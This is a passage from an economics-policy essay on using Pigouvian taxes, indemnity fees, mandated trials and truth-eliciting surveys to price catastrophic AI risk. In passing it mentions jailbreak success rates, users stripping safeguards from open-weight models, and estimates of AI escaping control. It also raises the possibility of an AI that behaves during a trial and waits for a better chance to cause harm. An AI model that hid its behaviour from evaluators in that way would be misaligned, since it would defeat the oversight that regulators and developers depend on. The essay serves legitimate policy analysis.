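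That shift could increase the danger, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models also have weaker safeguards to begin with. In Gray Swan's November contest, people tried to make models misbehave. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate of any model, and in 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, the highest.

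Casar's bill covers open-weight models by taxing a company that uses one to reduce its workforce costs, but it would not tax someone who used the same model to plan an attack.

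## Can anyone measure the risk that one model adds?

If no easily measured quantity tracks the risk, a government could try to tax the risk itself. The ideal tax equals the probability of catastrophe that a model adds, multiplied by the loss to other people. Both numbers are open to dispute, and the tax is proportional to each.

### How the tax depends on its inputs

| Added chance of extinction | Tax at $2 million a life | Tax at $10 million a life |
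|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | $1.6 billion | $8 billion |
| One in a million | $16 billion | $80 billion |
| One in a thousand | $16 trillion | $80 trillion |

At $2 million a life, Weil's company, which expected to earn $50 billion, would pay $16 billion instead of $80 billion and go ahead. The world would be $34 billion better off instead of $30 billion worse off. One argument for the lower figure is that most people are much poorer than Americans. But US agencies use the same figure for rich and poor Americans, and many people would object to a tax that treated a death in Malawi as a smaller loss than a death in Ohio.

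The $80 trillion in the bottom row is $10,000 for every person alive, which is more than many people earn in a year. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, so it is a poor guide to what people would give up to avoid a large one. But no company could pay even $16 trillion, so at a one-in-a-thousand risk the tax would amount to a ban at either value of life.

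Extinction would also prevent all future births. About 130 million people are born each year. Suppose that rate would otherwise continue indefinitely, and that each lost future life counts for $10 million, reduced by a fixed percentage for every year it lies ahead. Economists disagree about the percentage. William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, discounted the welfare of future people by 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review for the British government, used 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive anyway.

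| Treatment of future people | Equivalent number of lives lost | Tax on a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 8 billion | $80 billion |
| Discounted at 1.5% a year | About 17 billion | About $170 billion |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 138 billion | About $1.4 trillion |

With no discount, the total depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, which nobody knows. Some philosophers think that never being born harms no one, which would make the top row correct. Others think the loss of future generations would be the worst thing about extinction. Better data would not settle this disagreement. The value of a statistical life doesn't help either, because it is based on what living people pay for their own safety.

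### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman argued that the value of preventing a disaster could be infinite. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra dollar of consumption in a future that might go terribly wrong. His answer assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer, and that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman showed that fat tails arise naturally when people learn about rare disasters from limited data.

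Suppose, as economists often do, that an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable whenever consumption falls tenfold.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance with a fat tail | Value × chance | Chance with a thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $100 | 1% | $1 | 1% | $1 |
| A hundredth | $10,000 | 0.1% | $10 | 0.001% | $0.10 |
| A thousandth | $1,000,000 | 0.01% | $100 | 0.000001% | $0.01 |

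With the thin tail, the worst outcomes add very little to the total, which levels off at about $1.11. With the fat tail, each worse outcome adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem because a cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up almost anything to make the future slightly safer.

Nordhaus replied that the infinity comes mostly from assuming that the value of an extra dollar can rise without limit. If that value stops rising at some point, the total is finite. If people valued survival without limit, society would spend nearly all its income on removing even a tiny chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth, and it doesn't. Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit and tied it to the value of a statistical life, but pointed out that the total then depends heavily on where the limit is.

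A risk tax that values each life at $10 million already has such a limit, so the theorem doesn't make the tax infinite. The theorem does show that when there is little evidence about the worst outcomes, the result depends largely on how the person calculating it chooses to treat those outcomes.

### Two developers and one catastrophe

Even a government that knew the total risk from AI would have to divide that risk among models, and the developer of the first model to reach a new level of ability would owe the most tax.

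A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. The first developer to build one determines what happens to the world. With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, so a tax on that added risk would be a twenty-fifth of what a lone developer would pay.

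Charging each developer only for the risk it adds can lead all of them to release their models when none should. Suppose that either of two developers alone would create a 1% risk of catastrophe and that both together would create 1.2%. The total is less than 2% because they use similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one model is probably in the other too. Suppose also that each would gain as much from its release as a 0.3% risk costs the world. If each expects the other to release, each expects to be charged for only the 0.2% it adds, so both release. Their combined gain then equals the cost of a 0.6% risk, which is half the risk they create.

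| Who releases a model | Developers' total gain | Total risk | Gain minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.3% | 1% | –0.7% |
| Both | 0.6% | 1.2% | –0.6% |

If each developer expects the other to release its model, it expects its own model to add only 0.2% to the risk. It pays tax on 0.2%, gains 0.3% and releases its model. The government collects tax on 0.4%, though the two models together create a risk of 1.2%, and the world would be better off if neither had been released. If each developer instead expects the other to hold back, it faces tax on the full 1% and holds back too. The same tax can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what the developers expect of each other.

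The government could charge in order of release, so that the first developer pays for 1% and the second for 0.2%. Nobody would then want to go first. But rival models often come out within weeks of each other, and each company could say that the other was about to release anyway. The government could instead split the total evenly, so that each developer pays for 0.6%. That is more than its gain, so neither would release its model.

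The even split is a mistake if one developer is abroad and will release its model whatever the tax is. The domestic developer then does add only 0.2%, and its release would be worth more than the harm it adds. So the government should take a rival's model as given only if it has no way of influencing the rival. Every domestic developer therefore has a reason to insist that its foreign competitors can't be stopped, and the government has a reason to seek a treaty.

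A model that only matches its rivals can still add a lot of risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that some harms grow with the number of users, and that people can combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more damage than either could do alone. A cheap copy of an expensive model might reach many more criminals. The leading developer may also cause some of the risk from a competitor's later model, if its own release shows the competitor what is possible.

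### How developers use marginal risk

The leading developers already use marginal risk in their safety policies to decide how careful to be. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies referred to their competitors' models when assessing the risk of their own. The researchers couldn't easily imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

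The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that "the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" given the unavoidable risks from other AI. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful company paused.

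The current policy sets some conditions on using this argument. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify continuing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. And if it is clearly ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. A tax on the first model at a new level would work in roughly the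 same way, except that here Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

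A tax on marginal risk would have a similar weakness. When a careless rival releases a dangerous model, a careful developer's tax would fall, because its own model now adds less to the danger. In the extreme case, either of two models alone would make a disaster as likely as both together do. Neither model then adds any risk to what the other already poses, so neither developer would owe any tax. Meta's 2025 framework has the same gap, because it counts a model as crossing the critical threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model.

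Developers also disagree about what to compare their models with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the technology of about 2023 from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that if the point of comparison keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

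A tax would handle small increases in risk better than a safety threshold does. Suppose ten models each add 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe, and a company's rule ignores any increase below 0.2%. Every model passes, though together they add 1%. A tax would charge the developers for each 0.1%, and so for the full 1%. *marginal risk is bs* argues that a company can keep its marginal risk low by moving towards danger in smaller steps, but smaller steps would not reduce the total tax. But the assessors would have to be able to detect increases as small as 0.1%.

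Events in 2026 show how hard it might be to decide which model created a danger first. In April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the threats posed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A tax office would have had to decide how much of Astra's danger Mythos had already created, given who could use each model and what safeguards each had.

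### Estimating the risk of misuse

Of all the catastrophic risks, deliberate misuse is probably the easiest to estimate, because criminals have a track record. The most detailed attempt so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and calculated the expected damage per year as follows:

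damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

For each kind of attack, they first estimated these numbers for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with an AI that could complete particular tasks in two standard tests of hacking ability. An assessor could in principle use the test results of a new model and the best existing model to estimate the expected damage from each, and tax the difference.

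Suppose that without AI, 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the total rises to about $253 million, so AI adds $203 million. If AI raises each number by a quarter, it adds $72 million. Modest disagreements about each number can therefore lead to very different taxes.

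Murray and colleagues found much larger disagreements than that. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risk from one kind of ransomware attack, then revised their estimates after a discussion. The estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. To cover the other scenarios cheaply, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. In the one scenario that people had also estimated, the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes predicted less danger from a model that was better at hacking, so under a tax based on its estimates, a developer could have lowered its bill by improving the model.

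The models estimated some added danger from the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues still advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which seems sensible. Their scale also ends at an AI that can complete every task in the two tests, so it can't distinguish between AIs more capable than that.

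A similar forecast exists for biological weapons. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With better safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, so the AI would add at least $12 billion of expected harm a year without these two measures and at least $1 billion with them. A tax based on these figures would strongly reward adopting both measures. But the forecast covers AI in general rather than any one model, and the DNA checks are up to governments and laboratory suppliers, not AI developers.

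Experiments can test part of such a forecast. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners attempted the laboratory steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, some with the help of AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core steps, so AI made no clear difference. For a typical single step, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes both an increase in risk, which would justify a tax, and a decrease, which would not. The models in the trial are also more than a year old.

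Trials like this one measure how a model compares with an alternative. Williams and colleagues correctly say that such comparisons are generally easier than estimating the total risk, but setting the tax requires the total as well. Suppose that attackers succeed 1.5 times as often with a new model as with the best existing one. The model then adds $5 billion of expected harm a year if attacks already do $10 billion, but only $50 million if they do $100 million.

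Estimates can also become outdated after a model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can weaken an open-weight model's protections by training it further, and that most evaluations of such models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A tax based on pre-release tests would therefore tend to be too low.

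### Estimating the risk that AI escapes control

There is no record of AIs escaping human control from which to calculate the risk, so estimates come mainly from asking people. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among people with excellent records in forecasting contests was 0.38%. Participants had months to debate and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but they barely changed their minds. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, while the average was about 14% because some people gave very high figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade.

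These are all estimates for AI as a whole. To set a tax, someone would have to work out what share of the 3% or the 0.38% comes from one model, and no survey has estimated that share. Averaging the experts' estimates wouldn't solve the problem either, because a few very high estimates would largely determine the tax.

Better access for outside evaluators should improve the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently, within a scope agreed in advance, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

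A tax authority would need inspectors like these, with a legal right to enter without the company's consent. They could check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, how often its models misbehave in daily use, and whether anyone was monitoring them. This would make it much harder for a developer to hide a known danger, but inspectors would still miss dangers that the developer had missed and their own tests didn't cover. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

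The US government could estimate the loss from an AI disaster by adapting the terrorism exercise it runs for insurers. Carpenter and colleagues describe the 2026 scenario, which combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud company. In one earlier exercise, the estimated loss from an attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. The exercise costs only a few million dollars a year, but an AI version would not estimate how likely the disaster is.

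### Choosing a target and adjusting the tax

William Baumol and Wallace Oates argued in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971) that nobody could measure the damage from pollution well enough to set Pigou's ideal tax. They proposed that the government instead choose an acceptable level of pollution, set a tax, and change it until pollution reached that level.

Suppose factories put 200 tonnes of waste a year into a river and the government wants no more than 100. A tax of $50 a tonne cuts the waste to 130 tonnes and a tax of $80 cuts it to 95, so the government settles on about $75. It never has to know how a tonne of waste affects the fish or what each factory spends to clean it up. Each factory cuts its waste until removing the next tonne would cost more than the tax, so the factories that can do this most cheaply cut the most. Baumol and Oates proved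 that this reaches the target at the lowest total cost. They didn't claim that the target itself would be the best one, since choosing it is a political decision.

Other industries have numerical targets for safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators do not accept a risk of death from a plant above one in 10,000 a year. A government could set a similar target for AI, such as a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and raise the risk tax until developers met it.

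The government would not know when developers had met a target of one in 100,000 a year. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, a thousand times the target, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.99% at the target itself. Ten such years would therefore be very weak evidence that the target had been met. The government would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident from the record alone that the risk was below the target. By contrast, river authorities can test the water, and aviation regulators can check their figures because aircraft fly tens of millions of hours a year and engineers can count the failures of individual parts.

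The government could instead choose a target it can observe, such as the number of times a year that AI agents break into other companies' systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done something similar since 1979. It studies faults at power plants and calculates how likely each was to lead to a damaged reactor core, given the safety systems that still worked. It counts a fault as a warning sign if the chance was at least one in a million. The method depends on engineers knowing what the safety systems are and how often each one fails. For an AI trying to escape control, nobody has an agreed list of the barriers in its way or of how often each one fails. If the government taxed developers for each break-in, they might prevent break-ins without making a catastrophe less likely, just as they could train a model to pass a test.

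Trial and error is also dangerous when one error could be final. If the river tax is too low for a year, the government can raise it and the fish may recover, but if the risk tax is too low, developers might cause the catastrophe before anyone adjusts it. This is a reason to start with a high tax and lower it as inspectors gather evidence, although that would delay some useful and fairly safe models.

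## Can a tax work when developers and regulators disagree about the risk?

If a regulator began with a high tax, developers would soon object that it had exaggerated the danger, and many of them would sincerely believe this. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks such fears are overblown. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. If two such experts can disagree this much about the same technology, a regulator should expect to disagree with the companies it taxes.

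Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study Pigouvian taxes when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. They conclude that an ordinary tax generally can't produce the best result if the regulator can't see what the developer believes. They propose that the regulator order a test of the model instead.

### An optimistic developer

The model has one developer and two periods, which can stand for two years. In the first year, the developer decides how many people to sell its AI to. Each user causes some harm to everybody else, but nobody knows how much until enough people have tried the AI. In the second year, the developer either sells it to everyone or withdraws it. The developer expects less harm than the regulator does, and neither can persuade the other.

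Suppose a million potential users each value an AI at $10 a year, and the developer charges that price. The harm to other people is either nothing or $20 a year per user. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance of the harmful case, so it expects $12 of harm per user. The developer thinks the chance is 10%, so it expects $2. By the regulator's estimate, each sale makes the world $2 a year worse off.

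A tax could charge the developer for the harm that actually happens, much as liability does. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, this tax would lead to the best result. But here the developer expects to pay only $2 of the $10 it earns per user, so it sells to all million people at once.

The result is worse if the developer can't pay in full. Suppose it can lose no more than its revenue, so that the harmful case costs it $10 per user instead of $20. Even a developer that agreed with the regulator that the chance of harm was 60% would then expect to pay $6 and keep $4, so it would go ahead.

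The regulator could instead charge $12 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer's opinion of the risk would then no longer affect the tax, and the developer would lose $2 on every sale. Once a trial has revealed the harm, the regulator can cut the tax to zero or raise it to $20, and the developer will make the right final decision either way.

But the developer will probably run too large a trial. Suppose that a trial on 1% of the population reveals the harm 63% of the time, one on 10% does so 79% of the time, and a release to everyone always does. Each person in the trial costs the developer $2, which is also the regulator's estimate of the cost to society. If the AI turns out to be harmless, the second year's sales are worth $10 million. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance of that, so it values finding out at $4 million, while the developer thinks the chance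 is 90% and values finding out at $9 million. The paper's formula then gives a best trial size of 167,000 people using the regulator's estimate and 412,000 using the developer's.

An extra charge on the trial could correct this, but the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is. In the example, it is about $4.2 million for a trial of 167,000 people. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, they would all claim to be pessimists, because pessimists would pay less. Charging every developer the same higher rate doesn't work either. At $14.50 a person, the optimistic developer would test on 167,000 people, but a developer that agreed with the regulator would test on only 68,000.

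### Ordering a test

Guerreiro and colleagues would therefore have the regulator limit the trial to 167,000 people, look at the results, and then permit or withdraw the AI. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to sell to all 167,000. The table compares the policies using the regulator's estimate of the risk, for a developer that suffers none of the harm itself.

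| Policy | Users in the first year | Second year | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | Sold even if harmful | –$4.0 million |
| Tax on actual harm | 1,000,000 | Withdrawn if harmful | $2.0 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 412,000 | Sold only if the trial shows no harm | $2.8 million |
| Ordered trial, then a decision | 167,000 | Sold only if the trial shows no harm | $3.0 million |

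The ordered trial is best, but it beats the tax on expected harm by only about $170,000. With these figures, a regulator that already had such a tax would gain little by replacing it with an ordered trial.

A tax could match the ordered trial exactly by taking more than the entire revenue of any developer that did not sell to the number of people the regulator had chosen. But this would really be a limit on sales, enforced by the tax office. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities depended on the regulator not knowing costs, whereas the difficulty here is that the regulator does not know what the developer believes.

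An earlier draft by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that regulatory approval alone was not enough and recommended compulsory testing together with liability, but the remedy in the 2026 version does not require liability.

Calling the ordered trial "best" also assumes that the regulator's estimate is right, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 10% is correct, selling to everyone at once and withdrawing the AI only if it proved harmful would be worth $17 million. The ordered trial would be worth about $9 million, so the regulator's caution would cost society about $8 million. The case for the order therefore depends on whether there is good reason to trust the regulator's estimate over the developer's. The developer has an obvious reason to be too optimistic, since it keeps the profit.

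Regulators already use staged releases outside AI. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in 2015, where firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. AI developers sometimes limit a release without being ordered to. When the economists first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

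### Would a trial reveal a catastrophe?

The case for staged testing depends on three assumptions that fit ordinary products better than the most dangerous AI.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume a single developer, so a delay costs it only a year's sales. In a race, a developer that delays may lose the whole market, and a less careful rival abroad may take over. Developers also have less reason to run good trials if the results help their rivals, since a trial of one model also gives evidence about similar ones.

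They also assume that a developer can withdraw its AI. As a special case, they consider a release that nobody can undo. A trial is then useless, and the regulator should permit the AI if its benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. In the example, the regulator would forbid it. But some trials are reversible even when the full release isn't. The developer of an open-weight model could first offer it through its own website, where it can switch the model off, and publish the weights only after the regulator has seen the results. Staged testing seems especially valuable in such cases.

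Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a small trial does little harm and reveals the larger danger, which is their hardest assumption to accept for catastrophes. In the model, harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on a sixth of the population does a sixth of the damage. But extinction is equally bad whether an AI escapes during a trial with a thousand users or after a release to a billion. A trial may also miss rare misuse. If one user in ten million would build a weapon with the AI, there is a 98% chance that a trial of 167,000 people doesn't include such a user. Experts who deliberately try to make the AI do something terrible would be more likely to find the danger, but Guerreiro and colleagues leave them out to keep the model simple.

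The economists also assume that harm in the first year is, on average, a fair guide to harm in the second. An AI that waited for a better opportunity to cause harm would violate that assumption. A trial could therefore resolve many disagreements about fraud or cyberattacks, but a regulator worried about extinction would still have to rely largely on estimates.

### Trout's indemnity fee

The risk estimate can include developers' views as well as the regulator's. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government survey experts, including developers, and charge developers a fee based on the answers. In return, the government would indemnify developers, meaning it would cover the damages they owed after a disaster. Every developer whose training runs exceeded a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each run. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive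 damages partly because he suspects that developers would respond to punitive damages by hiring better lawyers.

A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and the survey would supply the probability. If the experts thought a training run had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $5 trillion cyberattack, the fee for that danger would be $500 million. The developer would owe the fee even if it thought there was no such danger.

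The US government has long run a similar scheme for nuclear power, but it priced the risk crudely. It multiplied each plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout's version may share some of this fault. He recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and his sample survey question covers any AI of a given size. Like other taxes on computing power, such a fee would not depend on how careful a developer is, unless the survey also covered the developer's safeguards.

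A government can keep its promise to pay damages after a cyberattack because it can tax or borrow to compensate the victims. It could not do so after human extinction, for which, as Trout notes, governments are as judgment-proof as companies. For that risk, the fee does not insure the developer and can only discourage risky training, which makes it a pure tax. Trout says the whole scheme is a Pigouvian tax viewed from another angle.

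He would spend some of the money on safety research that developers need in order to lower their fees. Each of them would rather let its rivals pay for such research, so Trout would have the government add to their contributions under a rule called quadratic financing. The rule adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total:

project's funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

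If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million. The rule directs public money to research that many developers find useful, and the government doesn't have to judge each project in detail. But the rule also gives a developer a reason to split its donation among front companies, so Trout says the scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion.

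### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Nobody can check an expert's answer about a one-in-10,000 disaster, so the government can't just pay experts for accuracy. Trout would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* for questions where nobody can find out the truth. The rule gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

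Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. In the version that Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, a person's score has two parts:

answer score = ln(actual share choosing the answer ÷ average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(own prediction ÷ actual share)

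The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a planned training run has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 40% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each predicts that 10% will say yes.

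| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 17% | +0.83 | 0 | +0.83 |
| No | 60% | 77% | –0.24 | –0.31 | –0.55 |

The minority does better because its answer is surprisingly common. Simply paying people for agreeing with the majority would push everybody towards "no".

The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who is worried by what she has seen expects others to have seen something similar. She also expects those who haven't to underestimate how many are worried. So she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and saying "yes" is her best choice as long as most others are honest too.

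### Lying, collusion and other trouble

A developer has a strong reason to understate the risk in Trout's survey, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers would instead pretend to be pessimists. Trout suggests making the payments for high scores large enough to outweigh the savings, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that playing down the risk helps only its rivals. The second approach might lead developers to exaggerate the danger to raise their rivals' fees.

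Most respondents would therefore be independent experts, insurers, and public agencies with no stake in the result. The government would fine anyone who colluded, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants to poll the experts just before the survey. Someone who had seen such a poll would base their predictions on it instead of their own knowledge, and the scoring rule would stop working.

These safeguards deal with money, but experts on AI risk often have strong views about policy too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such methods and points out that they assume respondents don't care how their answers are used. An independent expert who wants to slow AI development has a reason to report a higher risk, and one who wants to speed it up has a reason to report a lower one. A modest payment is unlikely to outweigh these reasons.

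The serum also assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and now differs only because of the evidence each has seen. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call a similar assumption in a related method unreasonable in practice. It is especially doubtful for AI, where Hinton and LeCun have spent decades looking at much the same evidence and still disagree about the risk. Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking each person to predict what another person will conclude, once before seeing new evidence and once after. The change between the two predictions shows what the person made of the evidence, whatever they believed beforehand. A regulator could do this with experts before and after a staged trial. So far the method works only when the evidence points one of two ways, such as good or bad.

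The survey also measures tiny probabilities imprecisely, because respondents must choose from a fixed list of answers. It might offer a band from one in a million to one in 100,000, but the ideal tax is ten times higher at the top of that band than at the bottom.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but far from the setting Trout has in mind. Frank and colleagues asked thousands of online workers to flip coins in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest workers would report about 50% tails. Workers without the serum reported 43%, and those who knew that the serum's algorithm was scoring their honesty reported 47%, so the serum removed more than half of the bias. But the researchers didn't tell the workers how the score worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and says that most such studies test only the effect of telling people that honesty pays.

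An AI company with $500 million at stake would hire economists to study the formula. Lehmann describes an experiment on a simpler method related to the serum, in which players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. They ended up less truthful than people who received a fixed payment. He concludes that governments should not yet use these methods to make policy, and Trout agrees that the serum needs more tests.

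The Bayesian truth serum does have one advantage for catastrophic risk. It scores experts by comparing their answers with one another, so the government can pay them straight away. A reward paid after the event would give experts no reason to take extinction seriously, because they wouldn't be alive to collect it. Catastrophe bonds have the same problem with investors.

### Making use of disagreement

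A regulator might not need to collect estimates at all. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, a paper for the 2026 American Economic Association conference, propose a charge that lets each company act on its own estimate. The regulator announces in advance how a price will depend on some outcome that everyone will be able to see. At the end of the year, each company pays

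payment = (its own activity – the average activity) × price

and a company below the average receives money.

Suppose the outcome is the number of serious break-ins by AI agents, and the price is $1 million per unit of risky computing after 10 break-ins and $3 million after 30. Three developers use 140, 100 and 60 units. After a year with 30 break-ins, the largest user pays $120 million, the middle one pays nothing and the smallest receives $120 million, so the government neither gains nor loses money.

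A developer with evidence that its agents are hard to control expects a high tax, so it cuts back. One with reassuring evidence expands, but faces a large tax bill if it is wrong. Andrei and Garlappi prove that, in their model, the companies' choices then produce the best outcome for society that is possible without sharing their information. The regulator has to decide how bad each outcome would be, but it doesn't need to know what anyone believes or what cutting back costs. Companies that distrust each other's information rely more on their own, which makes the industry respond more strongly to the evidence.

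The proof assumes a very large number of small companies. With three developers, using one more unit also raises the average by a third of a unit, so at a price of $3 million per unit, the extra unit costs the developer only $2 million. Comparing each developer with the average of its rivals would mostly solve this. The formula would also pay small firms far too much. If the average were 100 units, a startup that used one would collect $297 million.

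A regulator must be able to verify the outcome while companies can still pay, which rules out extinction. Even when the outcome is break-ins, an over-optimistic developer does too much, because it expects few break-ins and therefore a low price, just as the developer in the earlier example expected a small bill for actual harm.

The companies that Andrei and Garlappi describe disagree because each has different evidence, and using all of it helps everyone. The developer that Guerreiro and colleagues describe is simply more hopeful than the regulator. If a developer's confidence comes from test results that the regulator hasn't seen, letting it act on those results may be wise. If the confidence comes from the prospect of a $50 billion profit, a mandatory trial is safer. The regulator can get some idea of where the confidence comes from by demanding to see the results.
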